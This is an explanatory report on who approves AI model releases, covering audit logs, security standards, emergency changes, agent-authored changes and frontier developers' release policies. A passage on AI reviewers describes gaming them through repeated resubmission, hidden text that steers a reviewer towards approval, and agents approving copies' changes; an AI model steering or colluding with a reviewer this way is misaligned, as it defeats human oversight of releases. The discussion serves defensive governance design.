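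All three assumptions can fail for ordinary reasons. An old script that still has a server password lets engineers bypass the checkpoint. A release officer going on holiday may lend a colleague the signing key. A system prompt that the assistant loads from a database after the check may differ from the one the officer approved. A company can look for such gaps by asking an engineer to try to release a harmless test change without approval. If the engineer succeeds, the company has found a gap to close, though a failed attempt is only weak evidence that none exists.

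### Records that the requester cannot rewrite

The release file is useful to an investigator only if the people it concerns cannot alter it. Sulpovar and colleagues' document store prevents authors from publishing their own drafts and protects its history with a hash chain. Each entry, including each approval, has a hash that covers its content, author, time and position and links it to the entries before it.

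Suppose the product lead opens the file in March and changes Wednesday's 7 to a 4. The fingerprints of Wednesday's entry and every later entry no longer match. To hide the change, the product lead would have to recalculate all of them. Someone who controls the whole storage system could do that, so the internal auditor should keep a separate copy of the latest fingerprint. A hash chain reveals tampering only if the company checks it, and it doesn't prevent tampering.

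The log should also include refusals and withdrawn requests. Otherwise the product lead could withdraw the request after seeing a 7, file a new one the next day and present a 5 from the second run as the only result. Even a perfect log can't prove that the release officer read the evidence before approving a particular version, only that the officer's account approved it at 15:10 on Friday.

### What the standards require

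The most detailed public requirements are in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls*. NIST wrote this catalogue for US government systems, but many companies also use it. This section describes the three controls that matter most for releases, as they appear in Revision 5.1.

AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that different people should hold, and to set access rights to match. The accompanying discussion adds that people who administer access should not also administer the audit function. At the invented company, the engineer who grants deployment rights should therefore not run the log that records their use.

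CM-3 covers change control. It requires the organisation to decide which kinds of change need control, review each proposal with explicit attention to security and privacy, record the decision, make only the changes it approved and keep the records. One optional enhancement requires testing before a change becomes final. Another requires automated tools that notify the approvers, flag proposals left undecided for too long and block each change until it is approved.

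The NIST control CM-5 restricts who can make changes. Its dual authorisation enhancement requires two qualified people to approve and implement a change, and NIST suggests rotating the people who do this to reduce the risk of collusion.

These controls leave much to the organisation. AC-5 contains a blank where each organisation enters the duties it wants to separate. The Missouri Office of Administration, for example, lists development, testing, system administration and provisioning among the functions to be divided among different people. An AI developer could list only accounting duties and leave out releases. CM-3 requires someone to approve a change but does not forbid its proposer from doing so. NIST suggests that organisations consider putting developers on the board that reviews major upgrades, which is reasonable if they advise on their own proposals without voting on them. A certificate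 of compliance with NIST's controls therefore does not show that requesters cannot approve their own releases. To check this, a customer should ask to see how the organisation filled in the blanks.

The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, similarly lists segregation of conflicting duties (control 5.3) and change management as separate controls in an annex. A company may leave out an annex control if it explains why. The companion standard ISO/IEC 27002 explains which steps of a change to keep apart. OSA's *AC-05 Separation Of Duties*, an online comparison of security standards, matches NIST's AC-5 to control 5.3 and to a control on access rights, so a company that properly implements either standard's controls in this area has done much of the work for the other.

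ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI systems, is less specific about who approves a release. It calls for an organisation to allocate roles for AI, set criteria for verifying a system and confirm before deployment that the system meets its requirements. Its controls include no separate entry for segregation of duties, so a developer with a 42001 certificate may have excellent tests and still let the product lead approve the results. The two ISO standards therefore work better together than the AI standard does alone.

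US bank regulators used to be more direct about independence. In their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency said that validation should generally be done by people who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it was judged valid. They warned that a model's users seldom challenge results that favour them. They also wanted validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings. To check whether validation had real influence, they suggested looking for cases in which it had changed a model or its use. An AI developer could apply this test by counting the releases that its release officer delayed, narrowed or refused last year. If there were none out of forty, the requests may have been very good, but the approvals may also have been automatic.

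The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new text keeps "effective challenge", but its discussion of validation no longer includes the advice that validators should have no stake in the result. The guidance is expected to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The change is smaller than it may look, because in 2011 the regulators had already said that independence was a means to an end and should be judged by actions and outcomes. They had also accepted that developers might do some validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically. The older wording is still the better model for an AI release, because a release officer can find out in a minute whether the evaluation lead gains from a Friday launch, but needs days and a lot of expertise to judge the rigour of 1,000 test requests.

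### Emergency changes

If the assistant starts including other customers' addresses in its replies at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and the on-call engineer cannot reach the release officer, waiting for approval would harm users. The procedure therefore has to let someone act alone in such cases.

Usually the engineer can return to the last approved version or switch off the faulty feature. Both steps leave users with only what the release officer has already approved, so the company can authorise them in advance. A fault that is also in the old version and needs a new filter is harder to handle. Adding the filter creates a new version that nobody has tested properly, and the filter might block harmless requests or miss half the leaks.

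For this case the compensating control is an emergency permission that expires, with a prompt review. A second engineer confirms the filter with the first over the phone, and the deployment system accepts it for 24 hours. During that time the release officer reads the change and the evaluation lead tests it. If no approval follows, the system should switch off the affected feature rather than restore the previous version, which leaks addresses. Approval after the event is a weak control when the change stays live by default, because the reviewer then has to justify an interruption. The expiry means that those who want to keep the change have to justify keeping it.

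The company also has to decide what counts as an emergency. The bank regulators allow early use of a model for an urgent business need, with limits, and a product lead could easily describe Monday's trial that way. A safer definition covers only changes that reduce harm that is already happening or about to happen. Someone outside the product team should declare the emergency.

NIST includes unscheduled changes within change control, so they still need a record and a review. The company should also count them. If 12 of 60 releases in a year used the emergency route, either the product is unstable or people are using that route to avoid normal approval. Similarly, the Federal Reserve suggested in 2011 that a high rate of bank staff overriding a model's output is often a sign that the model needs revision.

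### Teams too small to separate the roles

In a company of four, the founder may write the system prompt, test it and release it within an hour. Hiring an evaluation lead and a release officer would raise the salary bill by about half, and neither would have enough work to fill a week. Sometimes the team can rotate the roles so that a colleague approves each change the founder proposes. But a colleague who works for the founder is a poor check, so the company needs an outside approver.

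Smaller banks face the same problem, and Ankura, a consultancy, suggests that those with limited staff may need to use outside validators more deliberately. An AI start-up could pay an experienced engineer from another company to read its release files for half a day each month. The reviewer should choose which files to read, and a director or investor, not the founder, should decide whether to renew the contract.

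How much protection this gives depends on how many releases the outside reviewer checks. If the reviewer examines one release in five at random, a founder who carelessly approves ten bad releases has only an 11% chance that none of them will be examined (0.8 to the tenth power). But a single bad release has an 80% chance of going unexamined, and even if the reviewer does examine it, users already have it. Sampling can therefore discourage carelessness, but it can't prevent one serious mistake. For the few releases that are hard to reverse, such as publishing weights or giving the assistant access to customers' bank accounts, the reviewer should give approval before the release.

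Small teams can keep good records even without separate roles. Sulpovar and colleagues' software keeps the hash chain and the history even while the rule against self-approval is off. Turning the rule on later takes a one-line settings change and leaves the earlier history intact. The main risk is that nobody remembers to make that change as the company grows, so the founders could write down a trigger in advance, such as the tenth employee or the first thousand users.

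### Administrators who can switch the rule off

The administrators who maintain the software that enforces these controls can usually get around them. An administrator could turn off the approval requirement, release a change and turn the requirement back on within two minutes. Someone who checked the settings later would see nothing wrong.

SLSA deals with lapses in controls through what it calls continuity. When a change is made, the code-hosting system records which controls were active for that version. If a control lapses, even for two minutes, the company can claim its protection only from a new starting point after the lapse, and anyone who checks the record can see the gap. SLSA also recommends requiring an administrator and at least one other trusted person to permanently delete material from the history, and it allows such deletions only for legal or privacy reasons.

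Removing administrators' powers would be risky, because the approval system itself may break. As a compensating control, every use of those powers should be visible to someone the administrator does not manage. A common arrangement is a sealed emergency account. Opening it immediately alerts the release officer and the internal auditor, and whoever opened it has to give a reason the same day. The log goes to a separate system with a different administrator. NIST's control enhancements support most of this by calling for organisations to log the use of powerful functions, limit who can change live systems and review those rights regularly.

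The product lead may also ask the administrator to release the system as a favour, or the chief executive may order it. If the administrator complies, the release is an override, meaning that it was made against or without the required approval. The record should name the person who asked for or ordered the override as well as the person who typed the command. Otherwise the administrator will appear responsible for someone else's decision.

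### Conditional approvals

The release officer's decision on Friday limited the update to the customer's 200 users for 14 days, with closer monitoring. If nobody enforces these conditions, the company has in effect approved a full release.

Software can enforce some of the conditions. The deployment system can limit access to the 200 named accounts and withdraw the update on the fourteenth day. Other conditions, such as reading a daily sample of conversations, depend on people, and each needs a named person outside the product team. According to Charles River Associates (2026), a consultancy that analysed the new bank guidance, conditional use comes with documented limitations, temporary restrictions, closer monitoring, notice to those affected and a repair plan with a deadline. The repair plan is the easiest to neglect, because the product team has less reason to fix the six dangerous answers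 once the customer has the update.

Expiry dates can be hard to enforce. After two weeks the customer may rely on the update and see its withdrawal as a new harm instead of the end of a trial, so the release officer faces more pressure than on the first Friday. Telling the customer the end date before the trial starts helps. Repeated extensions would make a limited approval permanent in practice, so the company can also allow only one extension and require new test results for it.

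The Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 was stricter about serious faults. If validation found significant deficiencies, a bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it resolved them. If the deficiencies were too severe to fix within the model's design, the bank should reject it. An AI developer also needs the option to reject a model, because a condition on release can limit how many people a fault affects but does not make the fault acceptable.

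### When AI agents write, test or review the change

If the product lead asks an AI agent to rewrite the system prompt, the code-hosting service records the agent as the author. Software that only compares the author's name with the approver's will then let the product lead approve their own request. The sensible rule is to treat an agent directed by the requester as the requester.

The code-hosting service GitHub applies a version of this rule to Copilot, its AI tool, which can write a change and open a pull request by itself. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a user's approval of such a pull request does not count towards the required number of approvals, and another reviewer has to approve it. Another GitHub wording makes the reason clearer by applying the restriction to the person who asked Copilot for the change.

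The same principle is implicit in older security standards. NIST's rule of least privilege limits people to the access their work requires, and it also covers "processes acting on behalf of users." NIST warns that software with more privileges than the people running it can indirectly give them those privileges. If a product lead directs an agent that can deploy to the live servers, the lead can deploy to them through the agent.

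A product lead who directs one agent to write an update, another to test it and a third to approve it still holds all three roles. To apply separation of duties, the company has to know who directs each agent. Every agent should have its own account, not a copy of somebody's login, and the account should name a responsible person. If one agent starts another, or runs on a schedule, the record should lead back to the person who set the task.

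An agent can help the evaluation lead, for example by grading the 1,000 answers. The evaluation lead should control the agent's instructions, because if the product lead can edit the grading prompt, the requester is running the tests. The evaluation lead should freeze the grader before testing begins, just as the engineers freeze the update, and record the grader's fingerprint in the evidence file. A grader built on the same model as the update may miss the same dangers, so people should check a sample of its passes as well as its failures.

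Review by AI is a harder case, because an AI reviewer can be fast, thorough and available at any hour. Until recently, Copilot could only comment in its reviews. In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that a company can let Copilot's approval count towards the required number of approvals. The feature is off by default, and administrators choose where to allow it and which files Copilot may approve. New edits cancel Copilot's approval, and the requester can then ask it for another review.

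SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so one programmer and one AI reviewer do not satisfy its requirement for two trusted people. It lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from review for routine jobs, such as updating the outside software that a program relies on, but only if no single person can alter the robot's identity or code. An assistant that follows the product lead's instructions would therefore not qualify.

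An AI reviewer is a particularly weak check if requesters can resubmit a refused update. If it wrongly passes a bad update 20% of the time and each review is independent, a product lead who tries five times will get at least one approval 67% of the time. Repeated reviews by the same model are probably not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but small rewordings could raise it again. A requester might also hide text in the change that steers the reviewer towards approval. The company can reduce both risks by logging every refusal and requiring a person to clear the first refusal.

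An AI tool may also review its own work. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own agent. A company that also lets Copilot approve pull requests should check whether one copy can give the required approval for another copy's change, and block this if so. Two copies of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes, and the same requester may have started both.

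Agents can also change the release procedure. The scripts that test and deploy software, called workflows, are stored with the code and may have access to passwords. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a default precaution that treats the agent like an outside contributor, so its changes do not start any workflow until a person clicks a button. Administrators can turn this precaution off to save time. Even when it is on, the person who clicks may be the one who asked for the change, so it provides human oversight but does not separate the roles.

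A developer can protect those files by giving them stricter rules than the rest. Copilot might approve corrections to help pages, while changes to system prompts, filters and the workflows need approval from a person in the release office. Otherwise the product lead could ask an agent to delete the line that requires the release officer's signature, and have another agent approve the deletion.

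## Company policies: who approves a release at AI developers

Even if a company's software requires a release officer's signature, the company must still decide who that officer is. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks fills this role. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer fill it together, and at Google DeepMind, an internal forum does. The companies differ widely in how much detail they give about these arrangements, and none defines a role for the requester.

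### Which policies apply, and to which releases

Developers of the most capable models publish frontier safety policies, which set out the dangers they test for and the conditions for release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies.

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. For who decides, it refers readers to Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach. By August the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so Appendix B may soon be replaced.

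Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April. The Meta, Microsoft and xAI rules described here come from 2025 documents, which the companies may have since replaced.

These policies all concern the worst dangers. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The later document, written with regulators in mind, sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The invented company's Friday update, with its 7 dangerous answers in 1,000, would probably fall below both thresholds unless those answers gave real help with something like a biological weapon.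 Developers have other procedures for ordinary releases but publish much less about them. The rules below therefore describe the most careful approval that a developer promises, and a typical release may get less.

| Company | Who produces the evidence | Who approves | Who appoints the approver | Who can stop a release | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Own staff; an advisory group reviews it | Chief executive or a designee | Board appoints the chief executive, who picks any designee | The approver; the Board, by reversing the decision | Chief executive decides |
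| Anthropic | Own experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board appoints the chief executive; not stated for the officer | Either approver, read literally; Board and Trust in one special case | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Own staff, with some outside testers | Launch Review forum | Not stated | The forum | Not stated |
| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Not stated | The leadership team | Leadership team decides |
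| Microsoft (2025) | Own staff, who also recommend | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | Not stated | The same executives | The executives decide |
| xAI (2025) | Own tests | Nobody named | Not stated | Nobody named | Not stated |

Leaving out the requester matters because a company cannot check that the requester and the approver are different people unless it records who made the request. Presumably a product or research team requests most releases, and at all six companies those teams ultimately report to the chief executive.

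### Evidence from inside the company

Staff at OpenAI run automated tests on every covered model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model is dangerous enough to need special protections, they also write a Safeguards Report on those protections and the remaining risk. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have crossed a danger threshold, which makes it harder to move the limit after a bad result. The company's reviewers also make what it calls a holistic judgement, so the scores alone do not determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. The head of preparedness leads the technical work, according to a job listing covered in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

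Outsiders mostly take part by invitation. OpenAI works with independent testers if it decides that a release warrants them and they are available. For Gemini 3, Google obtained assessments from Apollo Research and other independent evaluators and gave the UK AI Security Institute early access (Google, *Progress Report*, 2026). These testers know things that the developer's staff may not, but they are in a weaker position than the evaluation lead at the invented company, who tests every update whether or not the product lead wants it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and argues for embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, which the White House accord of September 2026 also encourages.

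At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues then look for weaknesses in it. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each new model. If it publicly releases a significantly more capable model in between, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. For internal deployment, the analysis is due within 30 days after the company determines that a model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, so staff may already have used the model for weeks. The next Risk Report must then discuss whether the decision to deploy the model internally still looks reasonable. This later review is a compensating control like those used by small companies, and it has the same weakness because it happens after the exposure.

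Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review that precedes internal deployment. In another section, Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, reviews the risk assessment. This review is hardly independent evidence, because Anthropic trained Claude and the assessment concerns Anthropic's models, though Claude may well catch errors that tired colleagues miss.

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model for critical capabilities before its first external release. It can skip this assessment for low-risk releases, such as giving access to a few trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" accepts the risk. For misuse risks, it requires deployment safeguards only for external releases. For models that could speed up AI research or act against their developers' wishes, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use. Many internal releases can therefore go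 ahead with less evidence than an external release of the same model would need.

### Approvers and the people who appoint them

Under Appendix B, "OpenAI Leadership" means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision on each release and accepts the residual risk. Before that, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several functions, conducts an advisory review in which it examines the reports and makes a recommendation.

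At OpenAI, Leadership appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Members serve for one year, and Leadership may reappoint them. A member who recommends against several releases in a row will depend on the chief executive's goodwill for another term. The chief executive may never have used that power to punish anyone, but as the person who approves releases, he still controls the tenure of everyone who gives formal advice on them.

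Appendix B also does not limit whom a chief executive can designate to make the decision, so the designee could be the head of the product awaiting release. Adding one sentence to the appendix could rule this out.

OpenAI uses the phrase "separation of duties" in the same document, but in its security rules for dangerous models, where it governs which employees can access which systems and data. Under those rules, more than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure. OpenAI's rule for changing critical infrastructure is thus stricter than its rule for releasing a model.

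Anthropic requires approval from both its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the officer's post goes back to the first version of the policy in 2023. Together the two approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on the release plans that depend on it. The officer must also approve relevant release decisions between reports.

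The value of the second signature depends on whether the officer can safely refuse to give it. Anthropic does not state in the policy who appoints the officer or may dismiss them. If the chief executive can do both, the arrangement is closer to one approver and an adviser. The officer's other duties include proposing changes to the policy, interpreting it in doubtful cases and receiving reports of violations. This raises a different concern, because an officer who interprets a limit and then approves releases under it can loosen the limit without changing its wording, much as the product lead did by reading three dangerous answers as vague ones.

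Google DeepMind, the division that builds Google's models, also approves their release through a body called the Launch Review forum. Google describes the forum in a single sentence, without naming its members or chair, so outsiders cannot tell whether the people who want a release hold a majority on it. Google DeepMind (2025) promised that a model with critical capabilities would reach general availability only if "the appropriate corporate governance body" approved its safety case, a structured argument that the developer has reduced the severe risks enough. This promise requires approval but does not identify the approver. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the April 2026 update to the framework overall but found its new governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

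Microsoft's 2025 framework comes closest to describing a release officer. The executives who run its AI governance programme, or their delegates, receive the test results and a recommendation, then decide whether to approve the release. Their main job is governance, so they should have a smaller stake in any one launch than a product head does. The framework is also subject to internal audit and board oversight, which gives Microsoft something like the third line of the three lines model. But because the executives can delegate the decision, the framework has the same loophole that "designee" creates in OpenAI's policy.

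Meta's 2025 framework lets an unnamed leadership team approve a release or demand more tests or safeguards. It partly compensates by limiting what the team may approve, since Meta undertook not to release a model it still rated as high risk after safeguards. xAI relied most heavily on fixed limits. Its 2025 framework set numerical thresholds, such as a rate of dishonest answers below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. It assigned "risk owners" to particular dangers but named no one to approve releases. Fixed limits are useful because a score is harder to dispute than a judgment. But someone still has to choose the test and decide how to handle dangers it doesn't cover, and the public could not tell who did this at xAI.

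### What happens when a reviewer objects

OpenAI's advisory group can recommend a release, ask for more testing or find the safeguards insufficient. The company wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is a sensible request, since the group might otherwise ask for too much, but by making it OpenAI also shows the group that it dislikes excessive caution more than insufficient caution.

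Leadership may reject the group's advice or decide without hearing it. OpenAI states in Appendix B that the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by dragging out discussion. A company needs some way to act when a committee cannot agree, especially if a model is already causing harm, but Leadership's power to decide alone also covers a new release that could wait another week. OpenAI could keep most of the benefit by limiting that power to decisions that reduce risk, such as withdrawing a model or adding a filter, as the invented company does with its emergency changes.

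The Board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the Board may reverse a decision. This power is a veto, so a release goes ahead unless the directors act, and to act they have to hear about a problem in time. If the Board orders the company to withdraw a chat model the day after its release, the damage may be small, but a reversal that late achieves almost nothing if the company has published the model's weights.

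For European purposes, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, also oversee the risks. In its 2026 framework, OpenAI also commits not to release a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to write down why it considers the risk acceptable. The justification must include foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, which an investigator could compare with later events. However, the same chief executive accepts the risk under Appendix B, so the commitment limits what the approver can openly say more than what they can do.

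In ordinary cases at Anthropic, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of a decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. The Trust, which is set up to have no financial stake in the company, helps choose its directors. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two officers. Because it calls for both to approve, it is most naturally read as letting either stop a release by refusing. That would make Anthropic's procedure a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, with two approvals in series. The company could remove the doubt by stating that a refusal stands unless the Board overturns it.

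Google also has an AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and members of the board of its parent company, Alphabet. Google says the Council offers perspectives and recommendations on long-term questions. A dissenting member of the launch forum might find sympathetic listeners there, but the Council's role is advisory.

### Outside reviewers and complaints about the officer

Of the six companies, Anthropic has the most detailed independence rules, which apply to its outside reviewers. The reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the review and everyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those individuals and the people above them also may not have a family member, romantic partner or housemate at Anthropic. Reviewers also need expertise in how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead. The company consults its Board about the choice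 of reviewer and needs the Trust's approval, so the people under review do not have the final say over who reviews them.

Anthropic also wants reviewers whose incentives favour candour. For example, it would avoid a team whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. That wording would not exclude a firm that earns 60% of its income from AI developers, even though such a firm would think hard before publishing a harsh review.

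The bigger limitation is that the review can come too late to stop a release. Anthropic must arrange one only if the Risk Report covers a model that passes the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time, a power that Anthropic (2026) dates to April 2026. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the Board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days. Since the Board and the Trust ordinarily get the report after the two officers have approved it, the comments may arrive five weeks after the decision. By then they can only embarrass the company and improve the next report. Anthropic hopes to move towards finishing outside reviews before its Board and Trust consider a report, which would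 make the comments far more useful where those two bodies have to vote.

Employees provide another check. Anthropic shows the complete Risk Report to at least 200 of them, who can object if the public version hides something important. Until July 2026, its policy promised the complete version to all staff with regular clearance. They now get a copy with minimal redactions, a change the company attributed to its growth and the sensitivity of some material. At OpenAI, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. This lets them question a release that went ahead despite the group's objections.

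Staff who think that Anthropic has broken its policy can report it anonymously. The Responsible Scaling Officer is ordinarily one of the possible recipients. Because a complaint might be about the officer, Anthropic also offers at least one other executive who does not report to the officer, and complaints about the officer's own conduct must reach a member of the Board. The company also promises to protect people who report and to update the Board every quarter. The policy does not state the same guarantee for complaints about the chief executive, the other approver. A separate reporting policy goes into more detail, but Anthropic could easily add the guarantee to this one.

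### Exceptions for competitors, and changes to the rules

All three leading developers allow for the possibility that a rival releases something equally dangerous. The reasoning, known as marginal risk analysis, is that one more dangerous model adds little harm if a similar one is already available. This argument can be correct, but it is also the one a requester under commercial pressure will find most attractive, because a competitor's release both creates that pressure and gives the requester a way to justify their own release.

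Anthropic requires extra approval when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, with the Board and the Trust both explicitly approving the Risk Report. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards after a rival's release if it rigorously confirms the facts, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk, publicly admits the change and stays more protective than the rival. These conditions are substantive, but the ordinary approver judges whether OpenAI has met them. Google DeepMind treats the safeguards on comparable public models as one of several considerations in deciding whether a misuse risk is acceptable, and its rules for accepting risk require no extra approval in such cases.

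Anthropic's approach is the best of the three on this point, because it adds independent approvers when the usual ones are most likely to talk themselves into approving. Its weakness is that someone has to decide whether the comparison with rivals played a "major role" or merely helped, and the officer who interprets the policy is also one of the two people who could otherwise approve the report without the Board.

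If the person who approves releases can also change the release policy, they can loosen a rule instead of breaking it. Clark and Wilson's model addresses this by separating the people who change the list of permissions from the people who use it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the Board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then follows the standard procedure. That procedure ends with Leadership, so the chief executive can approve changes to the framework that constrains their own decisions, though the Board can reverse the approval. For the 2026 framework, the company presents material updates to the Board's committee "for oversight", which again is less than approval.

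### The chief executive as final approver

Accountability is one of several good arguments for giving the decision to the chief executive. After a bad release at OpenAI, it would be clear who had accepted the risk. If a forum or leadership team had decided instead, the public might find a dozen people who each thought the others were satisfied. A policy that gives the decision to one office greatly reduces what Thompson calls the problem of many hands.

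The chief executive also has a broader view of a release than anyone else, hearing about test results from the evaluation lead and customers from the product lead, as well as from the security team, the lawyers and the investors. The chief executive can also reassign engineers to fix a problem or tell the largest customer to wait, whereas a release officer can only refuse the update.

The strongest argument for naming the chief executive as the approver may be a more cynical one, that everyone else in the company works for the chief executive. If a policy named a vice-president instead, the chief executive could replace that vice-president after one unwelcome refusal, and would still control releases while taking less of the blame. On this view, OpenAI's policy at least makes clear who holds the power.

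Chief executives sometimes hold back. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In November 2026 he also announced a pause in general releases of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is weak evidence that chief executives in general will show restraint, since the first claim is Amodei's own account of his own company, and his restraint does not predict how other executives will act.

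The chief executive leads the organisation that wants the release. The product lead's deadline comes from the company's revenue targets, for which the chief executive is ultimately responsible. A chief executive who approves the release is in effect granting the company's own request, even if someone else fills in the form.

Even a perfectly honest chief executive with no bonus at stake could accept too much risk by doing the job as investors usually define it. Suppose a release would earn a company $500 million, and an accident would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $18 billion. A chief executive who cares only about the company should approve the release if the chance of an accident is below 25%. Counting everyone's losses, the limit is a tenth of that, 2.5%, or somewhat higher if users benefit a lot. Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI are public benefit corporations,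 a legal form that lets directors weigh other people's interests against profit but does little to make them use the lower limit.

It is also doubtful that chief executives have full information. Most of what they know about a model comes from people whose careers they control. OpenAI's advisory group reads the detailed reports, but its members must be reappointed every year. Crawford and Sobel's result suggests that a chief executive known to want a launch will tend to hear softened objections, and may later sincerely believe that nobody objected.

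Giving the decision to the board would solve only part of the problem. At most companies, directors also answer to investors. They meet only occasionally and know less about the model than anyone who has worked on it. An approver from outside the company would have fewer conflicts of interest but would know even less about the model.

But the arguments for having the chief executive approve releases mostly show that the chief executive's agreement should be necessary, not that it should be enough. If a second person also has to agree, the chief executive remains accountable, keeps the overview and can still order repairs, but can no longer release a model over the other person's objection. For that to work, the second person must be someone the chief executive cannot dismiss alone.

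A second approver delays some good releases. In the earlier example with two independent reviewers, the second was worth having if a bad release did more than about five times as much harm as delaying a good one. The delay is a serious objection to requiring a second approver for every prompt edit, but a weak one to these policies, because they apply only where a bad release might kill thousands of people.

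Anthropic is already close to this arrangement. It would need to say that the Board appoints and removes the Responsible Scaling Officer, and that the officer's refusal blocks a release. OpenAI would need to change more. For the few releases that are both dangerous and hard to undo, it could require the Board committee to approve the decision beforehand, instead of giving the committee only the power to reverse it. The directors could not study every model in depth, but they could privately ask the advisory group's members whether they agreed with the group's recommendation.

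### How little a policy reveals about practice

A published policy is good evidence of what a company has promised. If the policy omits a rule, that is some evidence that the company has not committed to it, although an internal manual may contain the rule. Readers also cannot tell from Appendix B how often, if ever, OpenAI's chief executive has overruled the advisory group.

Companies occasionally report their own breaches of policy. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic listed where it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step before answering, which could make a model look safer than it was. None of the listed lapses concerned who had approved a release, and the company judged that all of them posed minimal risk. Anthropic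 deserves credit for the list, but the people who broke the rules also decided which breaches to report and how much they mattered.

Anthropic has since promised that a third party will review roughly once a year whether it followed its main procedures. Of the commitments in these policies, this is the most promising source of evidence about what happens in practice. The review will cover only procedure, not the quality of decisions, so a careless approval with the right signatures would pass. Checking procedure will also take some care, because Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and the reviewer will have to match each decision to the version in force that day. Judging the decisions themselves is left to others, such as METR, which criticised the August Risk Report.

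OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major releases and to documenting the advisory group's decisions internally. Neither company commits to publishing how often a reviewer objected and what the approver did next. That would require only four numbers a year: releases requested, objections raised, releases refused or narrowed, and objections the approver overruled. The companies could publish these without revealing anything about how their models work.

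## Laws, pledges and proposals that divide the roles

A chief executive who both wants a release and approves it has little reason to give up the power to approve it, so pressure to separate the two roles will probably have to come from outside the company. Since 2025, lawmakers, the White House and several researchers have set out how AI developers should govern their releases. Most of their measures add a check before or after the decision but let the company choose who approves the release.

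| Measure | Status | Main check it adds | Does it bar self-approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Outside auditor and board committee | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Executive who monitors risk and runs no products | Not directly |
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Published framework that the developer must follow | Only if the developer's own framework does |
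| New York's RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Much the same | Same as California |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Licensed outside verifiers | No, verifiers supply evidence |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Government power to block a release | No, but adds an outside veto |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked, under revision | Registered evaluators, then a judge | No, but adds a narrow outside veto |
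| Apollo Research's design | Proposal | Separate board for internal deployment | Yes, if the board is independent |

### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary two-page agreement. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement's four layers of control.

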